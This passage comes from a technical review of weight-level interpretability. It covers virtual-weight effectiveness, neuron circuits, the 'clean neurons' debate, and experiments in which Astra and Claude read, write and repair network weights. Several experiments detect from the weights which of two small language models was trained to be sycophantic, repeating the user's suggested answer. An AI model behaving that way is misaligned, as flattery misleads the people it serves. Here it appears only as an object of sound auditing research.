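| Tokens→OV→Features | A token or position that a head copies from, to a feature | 83.9 million |
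| QK | Two tokens or positions, to how strongly a head attends from one to the other | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of raw weights.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

To find out which of these connections matter, Turner and colleagues estimated each weight's effectiveness, which is roughly the KL divergence that removing it would cause:

effectiveness(*w*) = ½ · average of Var_p(*a*)

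Here *a* lists the amounts that the weight adds to all the logits at one position, and Var_p is the variance of those amounts when each token counts in proportion to its predicted probability. A weight that raised every logit equally would have zero variance, which is right because it would not change the probabilities. Many of the weights affect only one logit *j*, and for them the formula becomes:

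effectiveness(*w*) = ½ *w*² · average of *s*² *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)

*p*ⱼ is the probability of token *j*. For a weight from the current token, *s* is 1 when that token is present and 0 otherwise.

A weight's size can mislead because of the factor *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ). For example, when a token is present, a weight of 2 from it to a continuation with probability 0.001 contributes about 0.002, while a weight of 1 from the same token to a continuation with probability 0.3 contributes about 0.105. The smaller weight has about 50 times the effect, because changing the score of a very unlikely continuation hardly affects the model's predictions.

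Helpfulness is the average of the loss without the weight minus the loss with it. For a weight to one logit, removing it changes the loss at a position by

ln(1 − *p*ⱼ(1 − e^(−*sw*))), plus *sw* if *j* is the token that comes next.

Removing the weight of 1 in the example raises the loss by 0.79 nats if token *j* comes next and lowers it by 0.21 nats if it does not. If *j* comes next 30% of the time, the weight raises the loss at 70% of the positions but still lowers it by 0.09 nats on average.

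In this example the effectiveness and the helpfulness are nearly equal. If a model's probabilities matched the true frequencies exactly, the two would be the same except for the approximation in the effectiveness formula. Removing any weight could then only make the predictions worse or leave them unchanged, so every harmful weight is a sign of an error that training has not corrected. This model's loss was still falling when training ended, and a more fully trained model might have fewer harmful weights.

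### When the largest weights mislead

The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", a neurotransmitter whose name appears in capitals in some paper titles. After "IN" it correctly predicts "E", although none of the three routes to the logits ranks "E" first. The highest-scoring token is " Mrs" on the direct route from the current token and position, "ely" on the attention route and "ATION" on the MLP route. "E" has the highest combined score because all three routes score it fairly high.

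The largest Tokens→Logits weight from "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight changes a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Turner and colleagues see no reason for it to be large except that thousands of tokens have to share 256 channels. It does little damage because the other routes usually make "utions" very unlikely. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". The top two go to "T" and "E", in that order, and both are plausible continuations in capital letters.

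But a weight's size is sometimes a good guide to its effectiveness. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights raise the logits of the Chinese full stop and of the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as " European". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list. Size is a worse guide for another feature, which responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages but has its largest weights on Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list but leaves some harmful weights among the helpful ones.

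The most instructive case is a feature that is strongly active only on newlines, mostly inside blocks of repeated declarations in code. The sizes of its weights are misleading. Its largest positive incoming weights come from positions in the text, but information about position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. The weight from the newline token itself is small. The feature is selective for newlines because of negative weights from other whitespace tokens. Attention brings in similar amounts of input at newlines and at other whitespace, and these negative weights usually keep the feature off at the other whitespace.

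The position weights here are real and large, but one can only understand them in pairs. A list of accurate explanations of individual weights could leave out the cancellation.

Effectiveness also varies much more across weights than size does. Among the Tokens→Logits weights from "IN", the median size is about a third of the largest, while the median effectiveness is about one ten-thousandth of the largest. Effectiveness spans ten orders of magnitude, but no gap divides effective weights from ineffective ones.

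### How many connections matter

Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The full model's loss was 3.38 nats.

| Share of virtual weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Removing weights by size did far worse in nearly every case. Removing 99% of the virtual weights, which leaves about as many as the original model has raw weights, badly degraded performance.

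They also measured the helpfulness of 7,765 virtual weights chosen at random. About 40% had a negative average effect and 47.6% had a positive one, though many of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Even so, tens of percent of the weights were reliably helpful. The positive effects in the sample added up to about 13 times the negative ones, so harmful weights are common but mostly weak. In every family, the most helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one.

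Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness and 13.6% account for 99%. The first figure would come to about 8 million weights, nearly three times as many as the original model has, and the second to about 45 million. These estimates are rough, because 2.43% of the sample is only about 190 weights and because the effect of removing weights together is not simply the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

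If each of the 8 million weights had a plain meaning, such as "after 'IN', expect 'E'", the expanded model might still be easier to understand than the original, despite having more parts. But no one could read that many weights by hand, and this model has only one layer.

### Too many connections, or the wrong units?

Turner and colleagues doubt that replacing effectiveness with a better score would help much, since so many of the weights are helpful. They blame the basis, which is the set of units they chose to draw connections between. Suppose 100 tokens end words, 100 others begin them, and any of the first group can come before any of the second. Describing this token by token takes 10,000 weights, but using one unit for "a word has just ended" reduces that to 200.

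This explanation is plausible, particularly as some of the transcoder's features were polysemantic and the attention heads probably were too, but it remains a conjecture until someone finds the better basis. Part of what a language model learns may be a huge number of separate facts about which tokens go together, and no choice of units would give a short description of those. The choice of units also cannot account for all interference, because the weight from "IN" to "utions" connects two tokens and involves no learned feature.

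These counts cover virtual weights, so they don't measure how many raw weights are interpretable. A single raw embedding weight, for example the entry for "IN" in channel 12, contributes to about 82,000 virtual weights: all those from "IN" to logits and features, directly or through the four heads, and all the QK weights that involve "IN". A short description of the raw weight would have to fit their combined effect. That makes it less surprising that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found rules for almost no single weights in dense models.

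### Circuits made of neurons

Turner and colleagues replaced the neurons because neurons tend to respond to unrelated things. Arora and colleagues asked whether this makes neurons a worse unit than learned features for tracing circuits. They used a test of subject-verb agreement on Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary dense model from Meta. Given "The parents", for instance, the model should prefer "are" to "is", and in a matching sentence with "The parent" it should prefer "is".

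They ranked each neuron by how much its activation differs between the two sentences, multiplied by how steeply the model's preference changes with that activation. Then they kept only the top-ranked neurons and held the others at their average values. With *m* standing for the average preference for the correct verb,

faithfulness = (*m* with only the circuit − *m* with everything ablated) / (*m* of the full model − *m* with everything ablated)

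Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit ablated and the rest of the model intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything ablated, 3.8 with only the circuit intact and 0.2 with only the circuit ablated, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

Earlier comparisons between neurons and the features of sparse autoencoders used the outputs of the MLP layer, which are the amounts it adds to each residual channel. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. This was one of two changes that made neurons competitive with the features. They attribute the smaller circuits to the nonlinearity, which fixes the neurons' coordinates but not the channels'.

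The other change was a better way to estimate the slopes. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several steps between the two inputs and can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which treats each nonlinear step as linear for the given input, for example by holding the attention pattern fixed. RelP needs only one backward pass, where they had used ten with integrated gradients. They used the approximation only to rank the neurons, and tested the resulting circuits in the original model. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

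In a second task, the instruction-tuned version of the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that represent the intermediate step, from the city to its state, and could change the answer by altering these neurons' activations.

Neurons also have practical advantages over features learned by a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder only approximates the model, which leaves an error that nobody can interpret, and using its features to follow a model through training takes additional computation. However, the neuron results still start from a chosen behaviour. Although 200 neurons are enough to choose between "is" and "are", this does not mean that any of them has one describable function across all text.

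### Are neurons already clean?

Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neuron poles have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that can be positive or negative has two. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and estimates, from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

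Those figures are far higher than earlier ones. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most lenient measure. Cammarata attributes the increase to better tools and newer architectures. When Cammarata retrained the image model InceptionV1 with modern design changes but the same size and data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

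The essay also offers an explanation for neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this growth recursive generalization. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responds to an arbitrary mixture of text.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. Including weaker activations brings in more loosely related material. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. This hardly matters when asking whether neurons mix things arbitrarily, but it matters more when explaining a weight, because a short rule has to cover the steam engines as well.

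Other researchers were not persuaded. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's estimate is compatible with Cammarata's figure, because someone could label most neurons and still not know how they work together.

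*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* gives contrary evidence from another image model, AlexNet. It reports that explanations based on neurons were less complete and less interpretable than those based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. AlexNet is an old network, so Cammarata could attribute this result to its design, but nobody seems to have tested that.

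### Testing the claim

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested parts of the essay in its technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, the loss rose by 2.9%. The weakest neurons differ from token to token, so this does not mean that 92.2% of the neurons are dispensable.

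To find out what a neuron does, they traced which parts of the model drive its strong activations and which parts use its output, then grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and a language model used it to judge whether the neuron would be active in a given passage, with 95% accuracy. But the comparison was with random text, which makes the test easy when a neuron responds to a narrow subject. A harder test was to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token from the description alone. The simulations undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. The descriptions therefore capture much of what neurons do when strongly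 active, but much less is known about what they do otherwise.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off experiment on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them:

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
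| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The contrast with Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons is less surprising given that their circuit only has to choose between two forms of a verb, while these neurons have to preserve the model's probabilities for every token. The contrast still shows how far a readable circuit is from a full account of even one prediction.

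inneratom-ai also found that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched a shared expert that is active on every token. Counting it, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends each expert a narrow range of tokens. That may not hold for the model Tigges and colleagues used, whose router depends much less on what the token is. Where it does hold, a weight inside an expert might have a simple rule, but the explanation for the rule would lie partly in the router.

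### What a neuron adds to the stream

Most of the older evidence against neurons as interpretable units concerns what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what each neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the Gospel writer. Judged by its output, this neuron has one function, although it might look polysemantic from its inputs, and an automated description of what activates it doesn't mention "John".

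Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of these represented something related to the fact.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons as practical tools in the companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons chosen for the purpose detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. These results are reasonable evidence that the meanings assigned to neurons are not just explanations fitted to examples after the fact.

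However, the 1% figure concerns only concepts that a neuron contributes at once. A neuron that contributes one concept in text about cookery and an unrelated one in text about law would not count against it, as long as the two never coincide. That is the right standard for interpreting a particular prediction, but an explanation of an individual weight has to cover both uses.

### What readable neurons imply for raw weights

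A raw MLP weight connects a neuron to a residual channel. Even if the neuron's function is clear, such as activating on mentions of Colorado, the weight into it from channel 12 can't be interpreted unless channel 12 also has a meaning. None of the neuron studies depends on whether residual channels have meanings.

If the Colorado neuron writes (3, 4) to two channels, rotating the stream can turn this into (5, 0) without changing what the model computes. Every test that Tigges and colleagues or Shone and Dunlap ran would give the same results after the rotation, apart from rounding, so we can't use those tests to determine whether the 3 and the 4 mean anything separately. Shone and Dunlap interpret the neuron's whole list of outgoing weights, which points in a meaningful direction, and a single weight is one coordinate of that direction.

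The evidence about the channels themselves is less encouraging. The 100-fold difference that Arora and colleagues found is in effect between the two ends of an outgoing MLP weight. Circuits are small when counted in neurons and much larger when counted in the channels that the neurons write to. RelP also improved the results for channels, so the exact factor depends on the method.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, gives reasons to expect such a difference. She thinks models compress many features into the residual stream but not into their neurons, partly because compression is needed much more in the stream. In Turner and colleagues' model, for instance, 256 channels have to carry information about 4,096 tokens as well as the outputs of four heads and 1,024 neurons. Superposition in both places would also produce too much noise, and correcting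 the resulting errors would probably not be worthwhile. If Linsefors is right, most raw weights would be unreadable even if the neurons were entirely clean, because each weight would connect a clean neuron to a mixed channel in the stream.

Even the neuron's end of a weight is less settled than the 90% figure implies, because that figure counts poles and each weight is shared by both poles of its neuron. If a neuron is positive on text about Colorado and negative on text about contract law, each of its outgoing weights pushes a channel in opposite directions for the two topics. If 90% of poles have one job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both poles have one job in about 81% of neurons. In gated MLPs, which Qwen and Llama models use, each channel also has two weights into the same neuron, one for each of the sums that the neuron multiplies together. You can't tell what either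 weight contributes from a description of when the neuron is active.

A good description of a neuron's strong activations could also leave out much of what one of its weights does. Tigges and colleagues found that strong activations are the most important and the easiest to describe, but removing the weak ones still changed the loss by 2.9%. For a model with a hypothetical loss of 2 nats, that would be 0.058 nats, hundreds of times the effect of any single weight that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled in Pythia-70m.

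Readable neurons would help more with interpreting the virtual weights between them. A virtual weight is the direct connection from one neuron to another, and rotating the residual stream does not change it. "The Colorado neuron excites the Denver neuron" could be a true and complete description of such a connection, and Arora and colleagues already calculate connections of this kind for particular inputs. Describing a connection over all inputs is harder, because normalisation in ordinary models makes its strength vary with the magnitude of the residual stream.

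Interference is likely to be the greater obstacle. Connections between neurons pass through the same crowded channels that produced the large weight from "IN" to "utions", so some of the largest connections will probably be useless. By inneratom-ai's figures, the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, and so nearly a trillion pairs of neurons in different layers. Turner and colleagues needed half a billion tokens to score 331 million connections, and they warn that their measures do not scale well to the largest models.

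## Reading the weights without running the model

Measuring connections on text takes a lot of computation and covers only the behaviour that the text brings out. Some researchers work from the weights alone, or almost alone.

### Image models and named neurons

The first-layer weights of an image model are easy to read because they multiply the red, green and blue values of pixels. One can display a first-layer neuron's weights as a small picture of the pattern it responds to. In later layers, a weight multiplies the output of another neuron, so the weight's meaning depends on what that neuron detects.

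*Visualizing Weights* describes how to read these later weights in the image classifier InceptionV1. The researcher first identifies what the neurons connected by the weights detect, usually with feature visualisation, which adjusts an image until a given neuron responds strongly. The weights between two neurons form a small grid, one for each relative position. A positive weight means that the first neuron's pattern, at that position, makes the second neuron more active. For example, a neuron that detects cars has positive weights for windows in the upper part of the grid and for wheels in the lower part.

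InceptionV1 has no residual stream. Its weights connect neurons directly to neurons, and a nonlinearity fixes the coordinates at both ends, so they are better candidates for individual explanation than most weights in a transformer. However, the method runs the model to make the images, and a person must recognise the objects in them, such as a wheel. It uses no dataset, but it still relies on knowledge of what photographs usually show.

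Reading one layer at a time can hide a simpler pattern. One neuron in InceptionV1 combines several detectors that distinguish black and white from colour. When Voss and colleagues multiplied the weights of adjacent layers, they saw that the neuron detects an absence of colour in the centre of its receptive field.

The same multiplication can give a misleading result when the nonlinearity between the layers matters. Boundary detectors respond to a change from fine to coarse texture in either direction, with a separate input neuron for each direction. Suppose a fine-texture neuron excites one of these inputs with a weight of 1 and inhibits the other with a weight of −1. Multiplying the matrices gives a total connection of zero, but in the running network the fine-texture neuron can still excite or inhibit the boundary detector, depending on which input is active.

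Voss and colleagues mostly looked at the largest weights. They did not know how much the many small weights mattered, but suspected they might matter a lot because many neurons are polysemantic.

### Tables for attention heads

In a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs, one can multiply the matrices until both ends are tokens. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* did this in 2021. Each head then reduces to two tables, apart from the effects of position:

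query-key table = *W*_Eᵀ *W*_Qᵀ *W*_K *W*_E

output-value table = *W*_U *W*_O *W*_V *W*_E

Here *W*_E is the embedding and *W*_U the unembedding. An entry in the first table shows how strongly one token attends to another. An entry in the second shows how much attending to a token raises the score of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. The entries are virtual weights, so interference can make some of them large even when they serve no useful function.

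The two tables together suggest patterns called skip-trigrams, such as "keep … in mind", in which "in" attends to "keep" and "keep" makes "mind" more likely. The tables also explain some mistakes. If the same head helps with "keep … at bay", it must also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in", because the second table does not depend on which token is attending.

But the tables do not amount to a list of skip-trigrams, because the attention a token gets also depends on the other tokens in the text, which a list of three-token patterns leaves out. Suppose "keep" has a score of 4 and ten other tokens each have a score of 0. "Keep" then gets 85% of the head's attention. If the text also contains a token with a score of 6, that share falls to 12%, although every table entry involving "keep" is unchanged.

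Gibson (2025) found a partial way round this problem in GPT-2 Small. Some first-layer heads spread their attention widely, and the total that normalises their attention scores is fairly stable within one kind of text. Gibson measured that total on a single calibration text and used it to approximate what the heads do on other text. Gibson could then identify from the weights which first-layer neurons respond to the general context, including some that had not been active on the calibration text. This method needs far less data than ablating weights one at a time, but the approximation depends on the calibration text being typical.

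### Removing the nonlinearity

MLP layers are harder to read from weights because of the nonlinear function φ. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied layers without one. Each neuron in a bilinear MLP multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs:

*a*ⱼ = (*w*ⱼ · *x*)(*v*ⱼ · *x*)

For an output that adds up the neurons with weights *u*ⱼ, the whole layer becomes

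*y* = *x*ᵀ*Qx*, where *Q* = ½ Σⱼ *u*ⱼ(*w*ⱼ*v*ⱼᵀ + *v*ⱼ*w*ⱼᵀ)

*Q* is symmetric, so it splits exactly into perpendicular directions *e*ₖ with strengths *λ*ₖ:

*y* = Σₖ *λ*ₖ(*e*ₖ · *x*)²

For example, a layer that computes *x*₁*x*₂ can be written as ¼(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² − ¼(*x*₁ − *x*₂)². The direction *x*₁ + *x*₂ raises the output when the inputs have the same sign, and *x*₁ − *x*₂ lowers it when their signs differ.

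In image classifiers, a few directions accounted for much of the computation and were recognisable as pictures. Pearce and colleagues used them to construct adversarial examples from the weights alone, which is good evidence that the directions describe what the network computes.

However, the decomposition replaces the raw weights with new units. When the inputs are pixels, an entry of *Q* is easy to interpret because it gives the effect of two pixels being bright together. The inputs between the layers of a language model are residual channels, which are as hard to name as before. The exact formula also applies only to models trained without φ.

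### Handing the numbers to a language model

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read, repair and write the weights of other networks. Its reading tests covered four kinds of network:

| Networks | What Astra had to find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 game-playing networks, about 17,000 weights each | The game | 4 of 4 |
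| 3 image generators, about 24,000 weights each | The shape they draw | 3 of 3 |
| The middle layers of 3 small language models, 7.2 million weights each | The training language and the copying heads | Language right in 6 of 6 attempts, heads exactly right in all 3 models |
| Pairs of language models, 270 million weights each | Which of the two is sycophantic | 0 of 4 attempts |

Astra did pick out the sycophantic model in all three pairs when it could also see attention patterns on texts of its own, but getting those patterns involves running the model.

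Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, sorted the experiments by what Astra was allowed to use. In the reading tests, Astra relied on printed weights alone only for the games and the shapes. For the language models, it wrote Python programs to analyse the matrices. This difference matters more for how a reader finds information in the weights than for whether it is there.

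The games were also easier than they sound, because the prompt described the inputs as grid cells, in channels with labels such as "agent" and "moving objects". Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, calculated the total size of the first-layer weights from each cell. For Breakout, the weights from the "agent" channel lay in a row along the bottom, where the paddle moves. As in the first layer of an image model, these weights are readable because the meaning of their inputs is already known.

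A much smaller model could do it too. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, gave the same prompts to a model running on a laptop. The model named Breakout, Pong and Pac-Man, taking 46 to 65 minutes for each.

Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that the image generators' output weights connect directly to pixels and already resemble pictures of the shapes. Even so, Astra drew outlines where the generators produce filled shapes. In the test on the language models' middle layers, Maier treats the copying heads as stronger evidence than the language, because Takehi and colleagues could check the heads by measurement.

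### Trees that Claude called frogs

A reader that knows the common datasets might get the right answer without understanding much of the network. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Ahmed trained image classifiers of about 125,000 weights and gave each one to Claude as text in a new session, without tools, dataset names or class names.

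| Training images | Network's accuracy | Claude's answer, with its confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, photographs of animals and vehicles | 82% | CIFAR-10 (90% and 92%) |
| The same, with the outputs reordered | 82% | CIFAR-10 (72%) |
| The same, with the weights scrambled | 8% | CIFAR-10 (45%) |
| Handwritten Japanese characters | 98% | MNIST, a set of handwritten digits (80% and 85%) |
| Cats and dogs | 88% | Real and AI-generated images (30%), cats and dogs (35%) |
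| Fast food | 53 to 58% | CIFAR-10 (45% to 60%) |
| Satellite images | 99.6% | Animal photographs (70%) |

The reordered network is the most informative. In the standard order, CIFAR-10's vehicles are outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9, and Ahmed moved them to 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude still found that these four outputs formed a group, so it was reading the weights. But it named the outputs according to the standard order, and all nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. It described the outputs for automobiles, ships and trucks as four-legged animals.

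In the satellite network, Claude again correctly identified which parts were connected but not what they stood for. It found a feature that favours output 4, and a calculation over the whole last layer confirmed the connection. The feature is most active on trees, and output 4 means "trees", but Claude called it "frog".

Claude's arithmetic could be very good. Some networks included running averages that start at 1 and lose a tenth of their old value at every training step, so after three steps 0.9³ = 0.729 of the starting value remains. Claude correctly inferred from values near 0.729 that training had stopped after about three steps.

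This inference also relied on knowing the default settings of PyTorch, the software used for training. A similar inference, about whether the training images were grey, worked less well. PyTorch's initial first-layer weights in these networks lie between about −0.192 and 0.192, so the weights for two colour channels start at most 0.385 apart. If the images are grey, the channels receive identical updates and the gap never changes. No gap exceeded 0.385 in the networks trained on Japanese characters, and Claude concluded that the images were grey. This was correct, but two networks trained on colour photographs of food also had no gap above 0.385, because their weights had hardly changed during training.

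In these sessions, Claude reported reading the first and last layers closely and only sampling the middle. For one of the cat-and-dog networks, it argued from 10 of the 78 hidden units that the evidence lay mainly at the top of the image, where one might expect heads and ears. Across all 78 units, the evidence peaked in the second of four rows.

Ahmed ran most conditions only once, and Claude had no calculator. Following 125,000 weights by hand may be too much for any reader, so these failures do not show that the information is absent. Models trained to read weights can apparently do more. According to Ahmed, those in *Weight Oracles*, which use code for some calculations, reached up to 99% accuracy at simulating small transformers.

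### Repeating the tests with controls

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the original study's experiments with Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on new networks. Kundu wrote the grading rules before each experiment and usually made three to five attempts per network. To control for guessing, Kundu also gave Claude ten untrained networks of the same shapes, and Claude correctly identified all ten as untrained.

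| What Claude had to find | Correct attempts | Usual wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Atari game | 14 of 20 | Breakout |
| Control task, with 8 inputs and 4 actions | 7 of 20 | LunarLander |
| Control task, with 10 inputs and 5 actions | 6 of 20 | Another benchmark with that shape |
| Shape that an image generator draws | 9 of 15 | Handwritten digits |
| Training language | 5 of 15 | English |
| Copying head | 15 of 15 | |
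| Sycophantic model in a pair | 6 of 6 | |

The Atari networks take the console's 128 bytes of memory as input instead of a picture. Claude correctly picked out the bytes with unusually large weights, then often identified them using maps of Atari memory recalled from its training. It named Pong and Freeway every time and Breakout four times out of five. It failed all five times on Ms. Pac-Man, where it found the important bytes but recalled no map that fitted them.

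Kundu added dummy inputs and actions to the control tasks so that the network's shape would not reveal the task. The first version accidentally had exactly the same shape as a network for LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts, including every attempt on actual LunarLander networks, so its correct answers there don't count as evidence. The second version matched another benchmark, which Claude named in 21 of 28 attempts.

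In the other seven attempts on the second version, Claude noticed the dummy inputs and was right every time. In one attempt, it reasoned that a dummy input is always zero, so its whole row of weights has no effect and receives no updates. Those weights should therefore keep the exact geometric relations they had at the start of training. Claude found the inputs whose weights fitted this pattern, counted six real inputs and correctly concluded that the task was Acrobot, in which a jointed arm has to swing upwards.

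The gap between how well Claude identified the mechanism and how well it identified the training data was largest for the language models. Claude answered "English" in all 15 attempts, although Kundu had trained equal numbers of models on Python, romanised Japanese and English. For the Python model, it measured a vocabulary of about the right size for code but dismissed this evidence. Yet its answers always included the copying head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current character and raises the score of whatever followed it. To find this head, Claude multiplied the query and key matrices of later heads with the output and value matrices of earlier ones. This is the approach of the 2021 framework, which Claude had not been told about.

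In the sycophancy test, one model in each pair had learned to repeat the user's suggested answer. Claude calculated how strongly each head copies answer labels such as "A" and "B", much as one would read an output-value table, and chose the model with stronger copying. Kundu supplied the embedding and vocabulary needed for this calculation, whereas it is unclear what Astra had in the original study. The training also made the difference unusually easy to see. There were only three pairs, so guessing would get all three right one time in eight. In a later test, the heads that Claude had named from the weights did not attend much more to the suggestion in the sycophantic model, though they might still copy it more strongly when they do attend to it.

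### From a correct name to an explained weight

Finding a game, a language or a copying head requires no list of example behaviours, so researchers can extract some information from weights without choosing a task. The sycophancy test is different because it starts with a behaviour and searches the weights for it.

But the answers are much coarser than an explanation of one weight. A head in Kundu's language models has about 98,000 weights in its four main matrices. Calling it a copying head describes what those weights do together, but not what any one of them contributes. The label also depends on a catalogue of known kinds of head, so a mechanism nobody has described would be harder to recognise. Knowing which dataset a network was trained on is even less informative, since networks trained on the same images can perform different computations.

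Size limits this approach as well. Kundu's most compact format needed about 2.6 tokens per weight. At that rate, the 67-million-weight language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed would take about 176 million tokens to print. For all but small models, the reader has to use code and decide in advance which products and summaries of the weights to calculate.

### Writing weights that have a known purpose

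The same experiments produced networks in which nearly every nonzero weight has an explanation. Claude wrote a controller for CartPole, a task in which a cart keeps a pole upright, by building a single neuron around the sum

*s* = 1.0*x* + 1.7*ẋ* + 19*θ* + 3.5*θ̇*

where *x* is the cart's position, *θ* is the pole's angle and the dots mark their speeds. The sign of *s* decides which way to push. The weight of 19 makes the controller respond strongly to a tilt, in every situation. Only six of the network's 4,610 numbers were nonzero, and it got the maximum score in all three attempts.

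This works because Claude chose the algorithm first. As Maier says of Astra's networks, turning a known program into weights is a real ability but does not show an understanding of trained weights. In Kundu's tests without feedback, Claude always wrote familiar kinds of controllers, and it did badly on Acrobot, for which it knew no good formula.

Astra's handwritten network for a simplified Breakout scored 517, while a network trained for 500 million steps scored 25. In two other games, Astra's networks lost to networks trained for the same number of steps. Astra also wrote a network of about 1.5 million weights for Go on a small board. According to Maier, this network, which had not played a game beforehand, won 54 to 55% of its games against each of two small trained networks, but 26 to 43% against a trained network of its own size.

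Claude's Go network won 85% of its games against an opponent of its own size, again without practice. Kundu had trained that opponent on far fewer games than Takehi and colleagues used, and a simple program won 42% of its games against it. In each of Claude's four Go networks, between 1.1 and 2.0% of the weights were nonzero. Some units had exact meanings. For example, a unit produced 1 when a neighbouring group of enemy stones had one free point left. These units resemble the parts researchers hope to find in sparse models, except that nobody had to discover what they do.

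Stronger models may write better networks. Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to write all 5,994 weights of a digit classifier and found that it did this considerably better than Opus 5.5. Fable's design resembled the hand-built filters and templates that researchers used before deep learning.

### Repairs that bypass the trained weights

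Repairing a trained network seems to require understanding it. In a single reply, Astra changed 3.5% of the 171,664 weights in a controller whose car always got stuck at a ramp. The car then succeeded in all 1,024 tests.

Kundu gave Claude two similar problems, with a recording of each failure. One network had to swing a car back and forth to climb a hill, but it always pushed right. The other kept a spacecraft hovering when it should have landed. Claude diagnosed both correctly. It noted that the second network responded to vertical speed but barely to height, and Kundu confirmed this by measurement.

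All five edits to the car network succeeded in at least 99.9% of tests, and the best edit to the spacecraft network succeeded in 85.6%. But nine of the ten edits disconnected the trained units and installed a textbook controller instead, and the tenth overrode the trained units. Claude had understood enough to see what was wrong, but it could make the repairs without explaining the existing weights.

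The best-known repair was to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeats itself until it runs out of room to answer. Astra traced the repetition to a direction that two MLP layers write to the residual stream, and subtracted that direction from 131,072 weights. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Both studies allowed the model to be run on practice problems, so the repair did not rely on reading the weights alone.

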